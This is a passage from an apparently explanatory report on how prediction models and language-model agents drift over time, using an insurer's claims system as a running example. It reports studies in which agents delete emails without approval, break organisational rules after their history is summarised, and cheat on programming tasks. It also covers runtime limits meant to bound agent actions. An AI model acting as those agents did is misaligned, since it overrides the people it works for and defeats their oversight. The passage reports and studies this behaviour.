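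Wong and colleagues found that workload jumped within weeks, which can make a system unusable even if its error rate is unchanged. They didn't measure the model's accuracy, although people cite the study as a case of a model failing. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct.

### Ageing and moving are different problems

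Poor results in a new hospital, like those of the chest X-ray model described earlier, often appear in the same lists as drift. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease. The models' median AUC was 0.76 in the data used to build them and 0.64 on other patients. About a third of the fall arose because the new patients were more alike, which makes them harder to rank. The rest combines the effects of differences in place, period and measurement with any overfitting, so it cannot be used to estimate a yearly rate of decline. But the fall of 0.12 is larger than any that Kopanitsa recorded over two years in one organisation.

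Some models perform about as well at new hospitals as they did where they were developed. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score*, tested a kidney-injury model from a single centre on about 500,000 admissions to six hospitals, and its AUC was similarly high at the original centre and elsewhere. Others need adjusting. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* describes a random forest that performed moderately well in five Chinese hospitals and better after researchers refitted it to local patients.

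An insurer that buys a model from a vendor should therefore test the model on its own claims before launch and measure later decline from that result. If the insurer starts from the vendor's figure, it will mistake the performance lost in moving the model to different data for rapid drift.

### Models that stayed stable

In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained six models to predict delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two German hospitals, then tested them on data from the following three or four years, which included the pandemic. No model's AUC changed significantly, and alerts did not surge when COVID-19 arrived.

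At one of the hospitals, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose by 45%, from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis was no more common and the model's AUC was stable. The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers link it to patient records getting longer. They also estimated the models' benefit to clinical decisions and found no significant change. Dedalus, a health software company, employs most of the researchers.

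The largest studies that found stability come from mental health. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) summarizes several of them. In one, a model kept its discrimination and calibration over about 13.1 million later visits, and rebuilding it every year brought no consistent advantage. In another, of 77,973 patients, predictions were miscalibrated early on, and a simple recalibration corrected them.

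Results for general hospital care vary. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes four models of hospital deaths in Maryland that stayed effective for more than a year before gradually declining. It also describes a UK study of heart surgery from 2012 to 2019 that found strong evidence that its models declined.

### Small repairs that worked

In their own test, Ma and colleagues built a screening score from a 2015 survey of US school students and applied it unchanged to four later surveys. Its AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 through 2023, but the score overstated the average risk in three of the four surveys.

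The smallest repair, intercept recalibration, multiplies the odds of every prediction by the same number. If the insurer's model predicts 10% for claims whose true risk is 5%, multiplying the odds by 0.47 lowers that prediction to 5% and a prediction of 20% to 10.6%. With 1,000 new labels, this repair met the researchers' calibration standard in 76% to 88% of repeated trials, and with 2,000 labels in 92% to 100%. Refitting the whole model on only 250 labels made the model worse, lowering its AUC by about 0.04. At 100 audits a day, the insurer would have 1,000 labels in ten days.

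Intercept recalibration can't restore lost ranking ability because it leaves the order of the predictions unchanged. It works when the overall level of risk has changed but the weight of each factor is still accurate. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a 2026 study of intensive care in Silesia, calls this level drift, as opposed to structural drift, where the weights are out of date. In that study, 15 of the 37 adjusted links between patient characteristics and death changed significantly between the earlier and later parts of 2010–2020, but the changes partly cancelled out and the fitted model needed only a new baseline.

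How often a model needs recalibrating depends on what it predicts. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained three random forests on operations performed in 2013 at Veterans Affairs hospitals and used a monitoring program to determine when to recalibrate them. Over the next ten years, the model for deaths was recalibrated twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmissions model six times. Recalibration targeted all patients together, and it sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened differences in performance between racial groups or between the sexes.

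*Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a six-year test of another kidney-injury model. Three well-timed updates, one retraining and two recalibrations, kept the model well calibrated, while the original version overstated the risk.

### Whether publication favours decline

We can't tell what share of models decline by counting published papers. Researchers who study drift have reason to choose models and periods in which something changed, and a paper about a hospital switching off its alerts is more interesting than one in which nothing happened. Other incentives can lead to decline being underreported. Van Calster and colleagues warn that when journals insist on a test with new patients, authors may report one favourable setting. Vendors also have an interest in reporting stability.

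The very large studies of suicide risk show that stable results do get published, but not how many others go unpublished. A fair estimate of typical decline would require listing models at launch and following all of them, whatever happened. Without such a list, the published results show outcomes ranging from no measurable change over several years to a loss of 0.07 in AUC within two years, but not where a typical model falls in that range.

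### Systems that change their own environment

Acting on a model's predictions can change the outcomes and make the model wrong. If a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because its model rates them as risky, the borrower becomes more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative. Predictions can also make an outcome less likely. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if a hospital model's warnings lead to effective treatment, fewer high-risk patients have the event. The model then appears to overstate the risk, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the model's warnings.

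Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining fits a new model to the cases that the previous one produced:

θ_{t+1} = the θ with the lowest average loss on cases from D(θ_t)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the cases it produces gives the same model back. They proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

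ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the environment, meaning that when the parameters change by some distance, the distribution of cases moves by at most ε times that distance. The loss curves upward around its minimum at a rate of at least γ, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if εβ/γ is below 1. If ε is at least γ/β, retraining may never settle.

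Suppose an insurer's model predicts a single fraud rate θ for all claims without receipts. If the insurer inspects none of these claims, 30% are fraudulent. A higher predicted rate leads to more inspections, which deter fraudsters. If each percentage point of predicted fraud lowers the actual rate by half a point, the actual rate is 30% − 0.5θ. With squared error as the loss, γ equals β, so the condition is ε < 1. It holds here because ε is 0.5.

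The first model, trained on uninspected claims, predicts a fraud rate of 30%, and fraud falls to 15%. The retrained model predicts 15%, inspections decrease, and fraud rises to 22.5%. Fraud is 18.75% and 20.6% in the next two rounds, and the process settles at 20%, where the predicted and actual rates are equal.

Now suppose each point of predicted fraud deters 1.2 points. A prediction of 30% reduces fraud to zero. The retrained model predicts zero, the insurer stops inspecting, and fraud returns to 30%. The cycle repeats, and every new model is wrong by 30 percentage points as soon as the insurer uses it. An operator who mistook this for ordinary drift might retrain more often, which could make the swings come faster.

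A stable model may not be the best one. In the first case, a model that always predicted 27.5% would hold fraud at about 16%. Its mean squared error would be 0.149, against 0.160 at the stable point, because rarer fraud is easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under further conditions on the loss, the stable model and the best one are close together when the environment responds weakly. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress that the two can otherwise be far apart, and give methods for seeking the best model directly.

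Fraudsters can also change how their claims look, for example by adding forged receipts or keeping each claim just below the sum that triggers a referral. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this kind of response with data on 18,357 loan applicants. The simulated applicants adjusted three of their ten characteristics, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default, while their actual risk stayed the same. Repeated retraining produced a stable model within a few rounds when applicants adjusted only a little, but failed to produce one when they adjusted a lot.

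The applicants' responses followed a formula, so the simulation can't show how strongly real people react. One common approach models what each person stands to gain. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that performative prediction instead assumes that the response changes smoothly with the model. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution of cases, which is untrue if fraudsters keep learning. An insurer will rarely know ε in advance, so the condition is more useful for recognising a cycle than for ruling one out.

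### Testing on successive later periods

Before launch, an operator can estimate a model's rate of decline by training and testing models on old data. Suppose the insurer has five years of audited claims. It trains a model on the first year, freezes it, and tests it on each later quarter. It then moves the training year forward by a quarter and repeats the process. This produces 16 models tested at an age of one quarter, 13 tested at one year, and only one tested at four years. Vela and colleagues limited model age to half the length of each record, so that every age had a full range of launch dates.

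Ordinary cross-validation can't replace this because it splits the cases at random, so the training data include cases from the same months as the test data. The Maryland study that Guan and colleagues describe found that cross-validation was a limited guide to long-term reliability.

The insurer should also test a freshly trained model on each quarter. Suppose a one-year-old model misroutes 6.2% of claims in one quarter. If a new model misroutes 5% of the same claims, age accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the older model's error rate. If the new model also misroutes 6.2%, the claims have become harder to route and retraining would not have helped.

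Slow decline takes a long time to detect. At 100 audits a day, a quarter yields about 9,000 labels, so the difference in error rate between two quarters has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. If the error rate rose by 0.1 points a quarter, the two quarters would have to be about a year and a half apart for the rise to reach that margin. Averaging over models launched on different dates helps, but less than it would if the models didn't share many of the same claims.

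A rare failure can also be hard to see in an average. If 12 of the 13 one-year-old models have an error rate of 5.5% and the other reaches 9%, the average is only 5.8%. Vela and colleagues therefore also estimated the chance that a model of a given age still had less than double its original error. The insurer could instead report how many of its 13 models stayed below its limit of 6.5%.

The rehearsal is fair only if each model uses just the information its makers could have had at the time. Using later claims to choose settings will make the old models look more durable than they were. Ma and colleagues avoided this by fixing the score's inputs and settings before testing it on later surveys.

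Such a test misses two kinds of change. It includes only events that happened during the five years, so if there was no major storm, it can't show how the model would perform in one. And if the claims date from before the insurer used any model, they don't show how people respond to one. Fraudsters may start to adapt on the day of launch, so the estimated rate of decline could be too low even if everything else stays the same.

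## Estimating how far language models and agents drift

A hospital risk model does one job, so researchers can measure its decline by testing it on later patients. Drift is harder to measure in language models because they do many jobs, often with no single right answer, and most organisations rent them from a supplier that can change them without notice.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) and its input text. Suppose the insurer now runs a claims agent built on a rented model. The input includes standing instructions (the system prompt), the history of the claim so far, notes from earlier claims, the results of database searches and whatever the adjuster types. A change in any of these can change the agent's behaviour even if the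 weights stay the same.

Drift has three main groups of causes. The supplier can replace the weights, reword the system prompt or cut how long the model reasons before answering. The agent changes the text it works from when it shortens its history or writes a new note. Tools and users can also change. For example, a repair-cost database might switch from pounds to pence, or adjusters might start pasting in whole email threads. The insurer would see more misrouted claims in each case, but the fix would be different.

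### ChatGPT's changing answers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. On a test of whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. On 50 easy programming exercises, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%.

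Some news reports concluded that ChatGPT was getting stupider. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the tests confused behaviour with ability. All 500 numbers in the prime-number test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, with neither version working out the answer. In the programming test, the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running as submitted, and Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

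Chen and colleagues later repeated the number test with both primes and composites, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. This was a much smaller fall than before, but it left accuracy at about the level of guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to spot, and this may be why they saw no ability to tell primes from composites in the March version. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very difficult to say whether either model is getting better or worse in general.

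A change in behaviour can matter to operators even when ability is unchanged. If the insurer's software expects the single word "refer" and a new version of the model replies with a polite sentence, claims stop being processed. The repair does depend on whether behaviour or ability has changed, because a new instruction may restore a lost format but is unlikely to restore a lost ability.

The March and June models were dated versions, and customers could keep using an old one for a few months. Other model names have no date. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT-5 responded to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. When they retested the same model name two months later, the balance between harmful behaviours, such as flattery, and helpful ones, such as pushing back, had reversed.

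They also found differences between ChatGPT's chat window and the API, which other software uses to access a model. GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each model and interface, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. Still, an operator should test a model through the interface that users will have.

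Any comparison between dates also has to allow for how much two runs of an unchanged model differ, as Kang and colleagues did for agents. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this check a null test and points out that Chen and colleagues had done something similar. They found that two runs of the same version differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. The change on the prime-number test was far larger.

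### Three faults in Claude Code

The most detailed account from a developer concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. For about two months in early 2026, users complained that Claude Code's work had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. Willison (2026) stresses in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that all three were in the software around the models, not in the models themselves. The dates come from Anthropic's account and from The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

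| Change | Began | Ended | Days in effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic made the first change to shorten long waits, after internal tests showed only slightly worse results on most tasks. The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The third change, combined with other changes to the system prompt, made the agent write worse code.

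These periods are how long users were exposed to the problems, which is longer than the problems went unnoticed. Soon after the first change, users reported that the agent seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic began investigating in early March. But each change affected different users at different times, and at first the company could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback or reproduce the problems through its staff's own use or its tests.

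InfoQ (2026) gives three reasons why. Staff were using different builds from the public, the deletion fault appeared only in resumed sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. A drop of that size is hard to detect in any case. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its test tasks before a change and 77% after it. If the maker tests each version on a separate set of tasks, it needs about 1,400 tasks per version just to reduce the margin of error to three percentage points. Running both versions on the same tasks usually takes fewer.

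Records of ordinary work can show a change that such tests miss. Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had moved from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the analysis, but the symptoms match closely.

An experiment by Kaplan suggests why reducing a model's reasoning can affect its behavior more than its developer expects. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful, and then asked it unrelated questions, such as whether it would seek more resources than its task needed. With reasoning on, its answers resembled those of a model trained only on correct advice even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but they changed at 90%. The same weights gave steadily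 worse answers as the harmful share grew when reasoning was off.

Kaplan's result shows that a model can pass a test with one reasoning setting and fail with another, so the insurer's validation record should state the setting, along with the model version and the system prompt. Because Kaplan caused this drift on purpose, the result does not show how often suppliers' updates have such effects.

### Rules lost when an agent summarises its history

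A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When an agent's history approaches that limit, the surrounding software usually has the model summarize the history, then discards the original and continues from the summary, a process developers call compaction. If an adjuster states a rule once, at the start, and the summary leaves it out, the agent no longer has any record of it.

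In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before its context was compacted into a summary, but it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions afterwards. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left out the rule about waiting, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. Repeating the rule in the next message cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also misstate the task, as one did by changing it from suggesting deletions to making them.

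*Governance Decay* (Shiyang Chen, 2026) tested whether the missing rule was the cause. Each of nine tasks included a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and ended with a request to break it. Seven models attempted each task three times with the full history visible and three times after it had been summarized once. They never broke the rule with the full history, but broke it in 30% of trials with the summary. By model, that rate ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for two others.

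A long history alone did not have this effect. GLM-5.1 followed the rule throughout an unshortened history of about 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of trials when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back. In a larger pool of trials, which included attempts to trick the summariser into omitting the rule, models broke the rule in none of the 90 trials where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary did not.

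Several of Chen's other results bear on how an operator sets up an agent:

- Repeated summaries make things worse. The violation rate rose from zero with no summary to 78% after four rounds.
- Rules specific to one organisation are the most vulnerable. Compaction raised violations of these by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms by only six, because models already tend to refuse such requests. An insurer's limit on what an agent may pay out is a rule of the vulnerable kind.
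- The model that writes the summary matters. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from those of another model, DeepSeek. An operator that switches to a cheaper summariser can therefore change the agent's behaviour without touching the model that acts.

These studies are stress tests, so their rates are not estimates for ordinary use. Chen kept the summaries very short and always asked for something forbidden. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of the rules on average, but they had inserted those rules into long records of other work.

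*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real programming sessions in which users had given 269 instructions. Of these, 81% survived the next summary; with a second judge model, the figure was about 75%. The summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The average loss rate therefore understates how often summaries drop the instructions that restrain an agent.

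In controlled runs, Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, although the software's instructions explicitly required summaries to keep such constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51, so the rise may be partly because models that omitted more rules also had more of the runs long enough to need many summaries.

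Task scores barely reflected this loss. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software summarised the conversation early and often or late and rarely. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules were only in the conversation. But losing the rules did not explain why agents started to cheat, because the cheating began before the first summary.

Restoring the rules after each summary works well in these tests. When Chen had the software copy the rule back word for word, violations fell to zero in all seven models, and the copying added only about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues used a small second model to collect rules from the user's messages and append them to the summary. On two-choice questions, where guessing would score 50%, this raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. An operator can also put rules in the system prompt,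 if the agent's software excludes it from compaction, or enforce them with a runtime contract, which checks the agent's actions without relying on its memory.

The cause of the loss is somewhat disputed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that rewriting a history loses rules but shortening it does not. It cites a set of programming tasks on which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising. But Salle and colleagues point out that both methods kept the original instructions, so neither could have lost them. In Chen's tests, removing the oldest messages without rewriting anything led to violations in 38% of trials, against 26% for summaries. The one method with no violations kept the oldest message, which contained the rule.

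### Notes that carry over to later tasks

Unlike compaction, which affects one task, stored notes can affect every later one. Many agents periodically merge their notes to save space. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and memory system tested in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, merging removed limits on how the agent could use a note. For example, the insurer's agent might have recorded that adjusters could accept roof claims without photographs during one storm. If merging drops the reference to the storm, a temporary exception becomes a general practice. In the tests, labelling each note with the authority it carried eliminated the unauthorised actions that the lost limits had caused.

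Notes also go out of date. In other tests that the same source describes, systems that only added notes did worse than systems with no memory once the facts had reversed, while systems that withdrew contradicted notes stayed accurate. Even accurate notes can do harm. Dabas and colleagues found that irrelevant notes about a user's private habits led models to choose worse tool settings.

These experiments compare memories that the researchers prepared or processed, so they do not show how fast an agent's notes deteriorate over months of ordinary work.

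### Changing tools and users

This cause has the least evidence. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) explains how a system can go wrong without any part of it failing. If someone renames a field in the repair-cost database, the search still succeeds, the agent still replies and the software still records the route. But the cost never reaches the model, so the agent routes the claim without it.

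They propose measuring how much each message helps predict the next one, given the messages before it. When they replaced messages with others from the same conversation, this measure fell by 87% to 92%, so it responds when the connection between messages is broken. They did not test it on a system that drifted over time, and one person supplied all 58 of their conversations between a human and a language model.

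Users' habits also determine which faults an organisation encounters. The deletion fault in Claude Code affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A team that finished each task in one sitting would never have seen it, but a team that left sessions open over lunch could have seen it every day, even if the supplier's average looked normal.

### Does drift speed up or level off?

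Two studies reach opposite conclusions about how agents change as they keep working. In *Agent Drift* (January 2026), Rath projects an accelerating decline. Rath combined 12 measures, such as how consistently agents choose tools and how often people have to step in, into an index on which 1 means perfectly stable. The index fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first, and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Systems that had drifted completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones.

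These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not from deployed agents, and they are hard to reconcile. The index fell by a total of 0.54 points over the first 100 interactions and the stretch from 300 to 400. Yet Rath also reports that the parts of the index fell by about 45% over 500 interactions, which is less than half a point. The study offers a hypothesis that drift accelerates and a set of things to measure, but operators cannot use it to predict how fast a real agent will decline.

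Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off. At each turn of a conversation, they compared a model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. D_t is the KL divergence between the two at turn t. They describe its course as

D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

Here g_t is the systematic change from one turn to the next, η_t is random variation within fixed limits, and δ_t is the effect of a reminder of the original goal. If g_t tends to lower a high divergence and raise a low one, D_t will fluctuate around a stable level. That level was estimated by fitting a straight line, a + bD_t, to the change in divergence at each turn. The estimate is −a/b, the value of D_t at which the expected change is zero.

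For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, a was 29.2 and b was −1.432, which gives an estimated level of 20.4. With reminders, the estimate fell to 17.6. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, Dongre and colleagues' table shows the estimate rising from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although they describe the fall as consistent across models.

The estimates are fragile because the conversations had only eight turns, which leaves seven changes to fit a line to. With reminders, the estimated stable level fell to 17.6, but the fitted line implies that the model would not settle there. Under that line, each turn multiplies the distance from the stable level by 1 + b. With reminders, b was −2.444, so the multiplier is −1.444 and any deviation would grow and change sign at every turn.

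For Llama-3.1-70B, the slope b was close to −1 with or without reminders. Pure noise around a constant average would give about the same slope, so the data are consistent with no trend over eight turns but are weak evidence of a force that pulls the model back.

Their second test, in which models played customers of a shop or an airline, gives better evidence for reminders. Reminders lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% in all three models and raised a judge model's rating by about 0.5 to 0.7 on a five-point scale. This is a useful improvement for a measure that takes little effort, but the test used small models playing customers, not agents doing the work.

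The two studies could both be right, since one covers eight turns and the other hundreds of interactions. An agent might stay steady within each conversation while its stored notes slowly get worse. Stable behavior is also not necessarily safe. In the rule-loss experiment by Salle and colleagues, the loss grew more slowly after the fifteenth summary, but by then the summaries were omitting 2.41 of the three rules on average, so few remained to be lost. Likewise, a claims agent that asked for photographs on 98% of roof claims at validation and now holds steady at 70% has stopped drifting but no longer behaves as validated.

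Data from real deployments have not yet settled the question. The Claude Code records cover thousands of sessions, but the supplier made three changes during the same period, so the records can't be used to determine what the agent would have done without those changes. Salle and colleagues studied 44 real sessions, but they checked each instruction only against the next summary and did not measure the effect on the finished work.

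The insurer could collect the missing evidence on its own agent. Each month it would copy the live agent, with all its notes, and have the copy route the 2,000 held-out claims. It would repeat the run with the notes deleted. Suppose the agent misrouted 5% of these claims at validation, and after six months the copy with notes misroutes 11% and the copy without them 8%. The notes then account for three percentage points of the increase. The other three come from the supplier's changes or the tools, since the claims and their correct answers have not changed. Plotting the gap between the two copies monthly would show whether the damage from the notes was speeding up or levelling off.

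## Deciding whether to prevent, limit or detect drift

An insurer can try to prevent drift, limit the damage it can do, or detect it early and correct it. These measures can work together, but each takes money and staff time, so the insurer has to decide which to rely on for each kind of mistake.

### What prevention leaves open

The simplest way to prevent drift is to freeze the model, along with its prompts, settings, stored notes and surrounding software. This rules out behavioural drift, but the claims and their correct routes can still change. An insurer that rents its model can keep it frozen only while the supplier offers that version.

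Training for robustness means choosing a model that performs acceptably under a range of conditions. Saria and Subbaswamy favour this approach for changes the makers can foresee. The insurer could, for example, choose the model that misroutes 4.5% of motor claims and 7% of home claims, because it tolerates a much larger shift towards home claims. But this kind of robustness doesn't help when the right answers change. A fixed model that sees only the claim can't be right about large burst-pipe claims both before and after the new inspection rule. The makers could solve this by supplying the current rule as an input, but they would have to foresee that such a rule might change.

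The insurer could also narrow the operating conditions by limiting the model to motor claims. Growth in home insurance could then not raise the model's error rate above 4%, but adjusters would have to handle 500 home claims a day after the insurer bought the home-insurance business. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes how to organise such restrictions for agents. Limits that several tasks share, or that change often, go into a separate "operating envelope" with its own version number. Handing a case to a person can count as a correct outcome, so an agent isn't penalised for declining a case outside its range.

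An input filter can't catch every kind of drift. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) distinguishes environmental drift, in which conditions move away from those certified, from generative drift, in which a language model's randomness produces a kind of plan nobody has seen before. An agent could produce such a plan for an ordinary motor claim. Restricting inputs also fails if the right answers change within the permitted range.

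### The floor under retraining

Continual retraining updates a model to keep up with changing conditions, but deciding how far back the training data should go is difficult. Recent examples are relevant but few, while a larger set includes examples from conditions that no longer hold.

Suppose each new model trains on the latest r labelled examples. Let v be the VC dimension, the measure of how flexible the class of rules is, and let D be the most that any rule's error rate can change between one example and the next. With constants set to one,

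excess error ≈ √(v/r) + rD

Excess error is the gap between the retrained model and the best rule in the class for current conditions. The first term is the error from having a limited sample, and it shrinks as r grows. The second is the error from out-of-date examples, and it grows with r. The total is lowest where the two effects of adding another example cancel out, which gives

best r = (v / 4D²)^(1/3)

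lowest excess error ≈ 1.9 × (vD)^(1/3)

With v = 10 and D = 0.0000001, the best window is about 63,000 examples. The limited sample contributes 1.26 percentage points and the out-of-date examples contribute 0.63, for a minimum total of about 1.9 points. A window of 10,000 examples would give 3.3 points, and one of 200,000 would give 2.7.

For the insurer, this value of D means slow drift. At 100 audits a day, any rule's error rate can change by at most 0.37 points a year. Yet even with the best window, which covers 630 days of audits, the retrained model could be 1.9 points worse than the best rule available. Because the floor is proportional to the cube root of D, drift has to be eight times slower to halve it.

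Getting labels faster lowers the floor, because less drift occurs between one label and the next, but keeping more old data does not. If the insurer audited all 1,000 claims a day, D would fall to a tenth of its value, the best window would be 292 days, and the floor would drop to about 0.9 points. These figures show how the quantities trade off but aren't forecasts, because the constants in the proofs are larger than one.

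Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, credit Long with showing that a learner can achieve the cube-root rate, and Barve and Long with proving it tight, meaning that no method can improve on it in the worst case. Mohri and Muñoz Medina stress that error bounds under drift should not be expected to shrink to zero as the sample grows.

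The floor is lower than in the worst case when the mix of inputs stays fixed and some rule in the class always gives the right label. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) gives a floor of roughly √(vD) for this setting, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. With the same v and D, that is 0.1 points instead of 1.9. Insurance claims probably don't meet the second condition, because senior adjusters sometimes disagree about the same file. The paper also cites proofs that, even when both conditions hold, no method can remove the floor for some common classes, such as rules that draw a straight boundary.

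### Retraining when the speed of drift is unknown

The formula for the best window requires D, which operators rarely know and can't estimate directly if each moment supplies only one example. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes a method that works without knowing D. The method starts with a window containing only the latest example. At each step, it compares every rule's error rate on the latest r examples with its error rate on the latest 2r. If the largest difference is small enough to be sampling noise, the method doubles the window and repeats the comparison. If the difference is larger, conditions have changed, and the method stops at r.

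The method's result is provably within a constant factor of what an operator who knew the drift in advance could guarantee, apart from a very small logarithmic term. If nothing has changed, the method uses at least half of the data. The proof requires independent examples and a way to compute the largest difference over all rules, which can be hard for a complex class of rules.

The constant factor matters in practice. Suppose the burst-pipe rule took effect 8,192 audited claims ago and changed the correct route for 3% of claims. Then no routing rule's error rate differs by more than 1.5 points between the latest 8,192 claims and the latest 16,384. With v = 10 and constants again set to one, the method wouldn't stop until the difference reached about 14 points, so it would keep doubling the number of claims and train on some with outdated labels.

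A fixed window of 630 days has a similar problem, because for the first 315 days after the rule took effect, most burst-pipe claims in the window would carry the old label. The insurer knows when its own rule changed, so it can relabel the old burst-pipe claims. Mathematical methods for choosing a window are more useful for changes that nobody announced.

*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) addresses the related task of estimating the current mix of categories, such as types of claim. The 2023 method must be given the number of categories and assumes that the list never changes. The improved version estimates the difficulty of the task from the data, so it still works when new categories appear, for example if the insurer starts covering pets. It has the same trade-off between using too few examples and using outdated ones.

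### Limits that hold whatever the model does

Limiting drift means accepting that it may happen and restricting the harm it can do. The most dependable limits are enforced outside the model. Suppose the insurer's payment software caps automatic payments at £100,000 a day. The cap works regardless of the model's accuracy or whether an agent retains its instructions. If audit results take 60 days, the system can pay out at most £6 million automatically before the first results arrive, however badly it has drifted.

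*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) extends this idea to more complicated limits. Before an agent can use a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action will stay within the agreed limits in every outcome that a model of the tool allows. A separate program, the Airlock, checks the proof and runs the action only if the proof is correct. In one example, an agent that books travel has €2,000 to spend and may book only hotels rated at least seven out of ten. It can divide the budget as it likes, but the Airlock rejects a booking at a hotel rated five, even if the agent's owner earns a commission there.

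Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the limits hold for every agent, including a malicious one. The proof assumes that the tools' descriptions are accurate, that the Airlock's software works and that the agent has no other route to the outside world. Such a limit would hold however much the agent's behaviour drifted, but it could fail if a tool changed without its description being updated.

These guarantees cover only what someone can write as a precise rule, and enforcing a rule can't correct it if it requires the wrong thing. In the travel example, no formula determines whether a hotel is good, so the parties appoint an AI model with a fixed prompt to rate it and agree to accept the rating as true. The Airlock then guarantees only that the hotel has a rating of seven, which doesn't ensure that it is good. Similarly, the insurer's payment cap doesn't stop the model from sending thousands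 of honest claims to adjusters and delaying their payment.

Some limits also take effect late. *Agent Contracts* (2026) sets budgets for an agent's time and computing resources, but notes that stopping a model partway through a response would require support from its provider. An operator without that support may be able to refuse the next request but not interrupt the current one.

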